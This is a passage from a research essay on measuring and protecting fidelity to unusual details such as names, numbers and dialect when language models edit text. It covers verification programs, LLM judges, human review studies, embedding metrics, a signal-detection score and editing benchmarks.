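A required word may also have the wrong ending. *End-to-End Lexically Constrained Machine Translation for Morphologically Rich Languages* (2021) gives a Czech example in which the required word is "radikální" ("radical") but the correct form is "radikálnější" ("more radical"). This matters less for English surnames, which rarely change form. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a constraint can also push a model into continuations that would otherwise be unlikely, so the words around a protected name may get worse in any language.

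Translation systems can also be trained to use supplied terms. This lets them adjust a term's ending, but *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) reports that it doesn't guarantee that every term appears. *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (2025) reports that systems in the same competition came close to the maximum score on single sentences but fell short on whole financial documents. This is a reason for caution about long texts, though editing should be easier than translation because the required words are already in the original. There seem to be no published tests of using constrained decoding to keep a writer's details in English proofreading.

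### Comparing the two versions

A program can also let the model edit freely and check the details afterwards. It extracts the names, dates and numbers from both versions and compares them in both directions, as *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) does for documents about medical devices. Write n(d) for the number of times a detail d occurs in the original and n′(d) for the number in the edited text. Then

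missing(d) = max(n(d) − n′(d), 0) and added(d) = max(n′(d) − n(d), 0).

If the model changes one "Jonson" to "Johnson", the program counts one fewer "Jonson" and one more "Johnson". It can then restore the original, reject the edit or ask the caterer. The program needs to count because checking only that "Jonson" still appears somewhere would miss the error if the model changed just one of the four.

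The program needs a rule for when two forms of a detail count as the same. *VERITYGATE* (2026) compares numbers in model-written summaries with the source data as exact strings, which catches rounding and changed signs. The same rule would wrongly flag a change from "4.10 pm" to "4:10 p.m.".

An edit can keep every name and number and still change what the text claims. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gives the example of "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied", which contain the same names and numbers. A check that only compares these details would also miss an edit that swapped the times of two appointments.

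*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) combines such a check with small edits to scientific manuscripts. A model proposes a change to at most 40 lines, and the program accepts it only if the document still compiles and every citation and number appears in the records. Yang scripted the outcome of the most striking comparison, in which this method always preserved an unrelated sentence and whole-section rewriting never did. In 192 trials with a real model, the program accepted 144 edits. The other 48 failed because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format forbids, and adding a line to the prompt fixed this. But about 8 of the 144 accepted edits failed to preserve the unrelated sentence.

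A second language model can look for changes in meaning that a comparison of details would miss. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested this with 80 passages, changing one qualifier in each, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged whether the meaning had stayed the same. In some trials the rest of the passage was untouched, and in others a model had reworded everything except the altered sentence. The table shows how often each judge wrongly said the meaning was unchanged.

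| Judge | Only the qualifier changed | Rest reworded | Rest reworded, judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The checklist required the judge to check every claim, negation, frequency and degree of certainty. Without it, DeepSeek approved one passage even though its response mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". Part of the effect of rewording may come from other changes in meaning, which Kaliutau suspected in 20 of 24 rewrites checked by hand. The experiment also didn't test how often the checklist leads a judge to reject a good paraphrase. Still, the results suggest checking a text after each small edit, before rewording the surrounding text.

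### Do people catch unwanted changes?

A program can track changes without the model by marking every difference between the original and edited texts. That would improve on the usual chat reply. When Laban and colleagues surveyed 64 professionals about what they do with a model's new version of a document, 17 percent said they copy it whole.

People can still accept bad edits when they see each change. In an InkSync experiment, 35 people customised emails for a fictional travel agency and accepted or dismissed each suggested edit. The researchers had told the model to insert factual errors about half the time. Participants stopped 23.4 percent of the inaccurate edits. They stopped 43.5 percent when they were given warnings on edits that added new information and suggested web searches to check them. When another person also audited the finished email, the two stages together caught 73 percent.

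In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight suggestions for improving their own proposals, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65 percent of the flawed ones, and 31 percent of these students accepted all eight. Students who also had to write a reason accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions and no fewer of the good ones. Many of the reasons had little substance, such as "worth adding".

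Both studies concern new content, such as a false claim about Madagascar or an invented theory. The caterer knows the client's name and might notice "Johnson" at once, or might miss it among 40 harmless comma edits. No study seems to have measured how many unwanted edits people catch when they review tracked changes to their own names, figures or wording. Software could at least show changes to names and numbers first, so that people don't have to find them among the comma edits.

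### Who decides what to protect?

Codes, forced words and comparisons all need a list of details to protect. A detector can list most names and numbers, but it can't determine that the caterer wants to keep "ain't never". A language model could list more details, but it would have to guess what the writer wants to keep, as it does when it edits. Search-and-replace formats need no list because the model chooses what to leave alone. In the majority voting that Goto and colleagues tested, several runs of the same model make that choice. With tracked changes, the user accepts or rejects each edit after the model has made it.

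The caterer could write the list in a minute: Jonson, Kwik Kroissant, the date and time, 217, "revert", "ain't never". If the client's name is really Johnson, the program will also protect the misspelling.

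## How should fidelity to unusual details be measured?

A program can easily list every difference between two versions of a letter. Turning that list into a score is harder, because one changed digit can matter more than a rewritten sentence.

With its two typing errors fixed, the caterer's letter has 29 words. One editor changes 217 guests to 271, which makes the count false. Another keeps the number but changes the tasting "is on" Tuesday to "will take place on" Tuesday, which is unnecessary but harmless.

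### Scoring the two edits by hand

The edit distance used in the code-repair studies can also be measured character by character in a written letter. Changing 217 to 271 takes two substitutions. Changing "is" to "will take place" takes one substitution and 13 insertions. Counted in whole words, the two changes have distances of 1 and 3.

Nobody can work out a modern embedding by hand, but a much simpler version is easy. Represent each letter by how often it uses each word, and take the cosine between the two lists of counts. The letter has 28 different words, and only "at" occurs twice, so the squared length of its list is 27 + 2² = 31. The similarities to the original are then

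wrong number: 30 / √(31 × 31) = 0.968
new phrase: 30 / √(31 × 33) = 0.938.

The last method is to check which of the letter's six load-bearing details survive.

| Measure | 217 → 271 | "is" → "will take place" | Better edit by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters edited | 2 | 14 | Wrong number |
| Words edited | 1 | 3 | Wrong number |
| Word-count similarity | 0.968 | 0.938 | Wrong number |
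| Details kept | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | New phrase |

Zhu and colleagues use excess edit distance to measure edits to code. This metric would also give the wrong number a better score, but they combine it with tests that a damaged program would probably fail.

### Would a real embedding do better?

Published tests give little reason to rely on an embedding model to rank the two edits correctly, even though it takes account of meaning as well as wording. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes a long sentence about research grants for which "additional funding may be available". Changing two words but keeping the sentence affirmative gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Inserting "not" after "may" reversed the claim but gave a higher similarity, 0.98.

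Embedding models are particularly weak at handling numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 of them questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the figure, in this case 20 and 5 percent. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54 percent of the time, where chance is 50. For three-digit whole numbers, the rate was 50.6 percent. This is indirect evidence about editing, because comparing a figure with a threshold is harder than registering that the figure has changed.

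Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found that the similarity between two measurements depends strongly on how they are written. In the two models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". Embedding similarity may therefore miss a change from 217 to 271, since the two numbers share all their digits. An embedding that represented size perfectly would not solve the problem either, because it would put 217 very close to 218, and a booking reference that is off by one is wrong.

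The caterer's original and its two edits resemble the triplets that Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) use in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. Each triplet has a text, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the text but differs in meaning. A model passes if the text and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Embedding models passed almost every time when the distractor named a different person or thing. They did much worse when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. Comparing embeddings may therefore reveal that a letter now names another client but not that two appointments have swapped times.

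A model can score high on similarity and still remove a writer's dialect. Among the five models that Navneet and colleagues tested, the higher a model's similarity score, the higher its Identity Erasure Rate, and the model with the highest similarity score removed the most regional markers. With only five models, this may partly be chance.

### Eight general measures on real documents

Laban and colleagues checked whether general measures could replace the scoring programs they had written for 52 kinds of document. They scored 9,851 documents that models had returned after a round trip of editing, using eight measures: character edit distance, ROUGE-L (based on the longest shared sequence of words), three embedding models, BERTScore (which matches words by their embeddings in context), and two language models acting as judges. The judges rated from 0 to 100 how closely each document's meaning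 matched the original's.

GPT-5.4 as a judge agreed best with the purpose-built scores. Its rank correlation with them was 0.634, which explains 40 percent of the variance (the correlation squared). But many of the returned documents were obviously too short, which any measure can detect. Among the roughly 4,600 documents within 20 percent of the original length, the judge's correlation fell to 0.474, or 22 percent of the variance. The paper's statement that general measures capture at most 25 percent is therefore true only of this harder group. In that group, edit distance, ROUGE-L and one of the embeddings reached correlations of about 0.40, while BERTScore reached only 0.28, probably because it processes just the first 512 tokens.

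Edit distance and ROUGE-L gave scores that were too low to documents with harmless changes of wording, while the embeddings and the judges gave scores that were too high to documents that looked right but had serious errors. BERTScore also did badly in a separate test by Rizwan and colleagues, who compared real summaries of news articles with distractors that reused a lot of wording but didn't summarise anything. It scored the distractor at least as high as the real summary in 64 percent of cases.

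The purpose-built scores aren't a perfect standard. Their authors chose how much each part of a document counts, and they acknowledge that a scoring program misses errors in any part of the meaning it fails to read. Some disagreements may therefore come from the scoring program's mistakes. Kaliutau's checklist for changes of meaning suggests that a judge might also do better with more specific instructions than a request for one overall rating.

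### Counting both kinds of mistake

The list of surviving details gave the right answer for the caterer's letter, but an editor who returned the letter untouched, with "the the" and "recieved" still in it, would keep all six details. A test that counts only corrected errors has the opposite problem, because it doesn't penalise changes to text that was already right. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. It measures how many of the errors an AI reviewer finds but not how many sound passages the reviewer wrongly criticises, so a reviewer that objected to everything would do very well.

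An editing test can close both loopholes by including planted errors and planted details in the same texts. Let H be the share of real errors that the editor corrects, and F the share of intended oddities that it changes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study how people tell a faint signal from noise, combines the two into

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 2 percent becomes about −2.

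The formula assumes that the editor scores each odd-looking word by how wrong it seems and changes any word that scores above a threshold. Real errors usually score higher than intended oddities, but the two groups overlap. Lowering the threshold catches more errors and damages more oddities, so H and F rise together. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations, and moving the threshold doesn't affect it. It therefore measures how well the editor tells errors from intended oddities, separately from how readily it edits.

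| Editor | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 95% | 20% | 1.64 | −0.84 | 2.5 |
| Cautious | 80% | 2% | 0.84 | −2.05 | 2.9 |

The cautious editor misses four times as many errors as the eager editor, but it is better at telling errors from choices. Under the model, if it lowered its threshold until it also corrected 95 percent of the errors, it would change about 11 percent of the oddities, compared with the eager editor's 20 percent. An editor that changes errors and oddities equally often has a d′ of 0, however much it changes. Unlike F0.5, d′ doesn't depend on how many errors a text has.

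This method applies a standard tool to a new problem. It is not an established benchmark, and the two editors are invented. The assumption of equal bell curves may not hold for language models. Researchers could check it by giving one model several instructions, from "fix only the typos" to "polish this". If a stricter instruction only raises the threshold, H and F should both fall while d′ stays about the same. If d′ rises, the instruction has helped the model tell errors from deliberate choices. The minimal-edit prompts that Karpo and Chernodub tested reduced real corrections as well as unmatched edits, which suggests that the prompts at least partly raised the threshold.

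The test also needs many oddities, because good editors rarely change them. If the cautious editor changes two out of 100, its true rate could plausibly be from 0.6 to 7 percent, and its d′ from 2.3 to 3.4, a range that includes the eager editor's score. With 20 changes out of 1,000, the range for d′ narrows to between 2.7 and 3.1. Both d′ ranges would be wider if they included uncertainty in H. If an editor changes no oddities, z(F) is infinite, so researchers usually add half a change to the count and one item to the total.

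An editor with a higher d′ can still be the worse choice for some texts. In the caterer's original letter, with two errors and six details, the eager editor would on average miss 0.1 errors and damage 1.2 details. The cautious editor would miss 0.4 and damage 0.12, so it is better unless a missed error is more than 3.6 times as bad as a damaged detail. In a learner's essay with 20 errors and one intended oddity, the eager editor is better unless a damaged detail is more than about 17 times as bad as a missed error.

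### Benchmarks that do part of this

*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) is probably the closest existing design. It uses 89 synthetic research papers and 122 requests that each change one fact, such as the size of a dataset from 215 documents to 80. Labels show which sentences state the fact, which depend on it, and which are unrelated and should stay the same. In the dataset example, keeping the unusual phrase "neither tiny nor sprawling" would be a mistake, because it doesn't fit a dataset of 80 documents.

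In 461 hard cases, a sentence depended on the fact without repeating the number or its usual label. Five systems handled between 15 and 70 percent of these cases correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 did best. Asking Opus to write a plan first lowered its score from 70.5 to 55.5 percent. Kruthof also defines a score for damage to unrelated sentences but doesn't report it for the models.

Two checks from *EditPropBench* would be useful in a test of unusual details. The first runs dummy editors, such as a program that returns the text unchanged, to make sure they don't score well. The second combines exact matching with a language model as judge. For the best system, exact matching marked only 30 of the 461 hard cases as correct, and the judge accepted another 295 that used different wording. Exact matching is usually enough for names and figures, but a judge could help decide whether a rewritten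 sentence still makes the same claim.

Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) do report damage separately in *WordInferBench*, but for formatting rather than wording. They took real Word documents, removed the formatting from one object, such as a heading or a table, and asked AI agents to restore it. Each of the 280 tasks comes with three versions of the instructions. The first lists every change, the second points to an object to imitate, and the third, the vaguest, leaves the agent to work out the right format from the document. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 did best, restoring the object completely in 62.9 percent of cases with the first version, 77.1 percent with the second and 40.7 percent with the third. Nine people working under the same conditions achieved 50, 43.3 and 34 percent, mostly because they overlooked some settings.

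With the vaguest instruction, the same agent left everything else intact in 89.6 percent of cases. In the rest, it changed something unrelated to the request. Changes to the text itself were among the common failures across the agents. A failure rate of about 10 percent is high for a request about one object's format, although the check is strict, since a single difference anywhere else counts as a failure. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies.

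Larger collections were built for other purposes. *Bridging the Editing Gap in LLMs* (2025) introduces InstrEditBench, with more than 30,000 precise editing tasks in wiki text, LaTeX, code and other formal languages. A model trained on it did up to 10 percent better than leading models. *HyperEdit* (2025) describes existing work on editing as fragmented across tasks and domains. None of these benchmarks seems to test whether a model can correct real mistakes while leaving nearby odd names, dialect and jokes unchanged.

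### What a test of unusual details would need

The test should cover facts and identifiers, names, dialect and register, and deliberate oddities, with a separate fidelity score (F) for each. A single average could hide the fact that a model standardises most dialect even though it never changes a date.

Each rare form should also be compared with a common one. If half of a set of otherwise identical letters are addressed to a Ms Jonson and half to a Ms Johnson, the difference in how often the model changes each name shows how much rarity matters. The common name provides a baseline for ordinary copying errors, much as Kawakatsu and Ishiyama estimated how many repaired equations misreading alone would produce. In some letters, "Jonson" should be a mistake, with the client's signature reading "Johnson". A model that always keeps odd names would miss these errors, and only a model that uses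 the context would do well on both kinds of letter.

Whether a change is wanted depends on the request, as with "ain't never", so each detail needs a separate label for each instruction. Writers are best placed to supply these labels, and they should do so before they see any edits. In the experiment by Baumler and colleagues, people felt that edited drafts represented their style even when the measurements suggested otherwise, so seeing a polished version might change what writers remember intending. Writers' intentions don't settle every case, because someone who believes that "recieved" is correct did intend to type it and would still want it fixed.

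Other people should check the labels too. Ding and colleagues had annotators carry out each edit before seeing the expected result, then removed tasks that all three members of a group found faulty, which left 280 of 312. A similar check would reveal oddities that no reader could recognise as intended. These can fairly test whether a model asks the user about an oddity, but not whether it can tell that the oddity is intended.

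Weights for harm should come from people who would bear the consequences, such as the caterer and the client, and researchers should also publish the unweighted counts. Otherwise, a model's rank could depend on whether somebody decided that a wrong surname is five or ten times as bad as a missing comma. Researchers should separately count changes to ordinary words that are neither planted errors nor planted details, since d′ does not include them. A repair should count towards H only if it is correct, which excludes changing "recieved" to "relieved".

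The planted errors have to be hard enough to tell good editors apart. In the psychology papers, the first set of errors was so basic that models found nearly all of them. Making better errors required deleting text as well as altering it. Doubled words and common misspellings would probably be too easy as well, while a wrong weekday or a name spelled two ways would be harder.

Finally, the texts have to be new, because developers may train later models on any test that researchers publish. Keeping some of the letters private would help, but each new round should also use different names, since a model that has learned to leave "Jonson" alone may still turn "Thomsen" into "Thomson".
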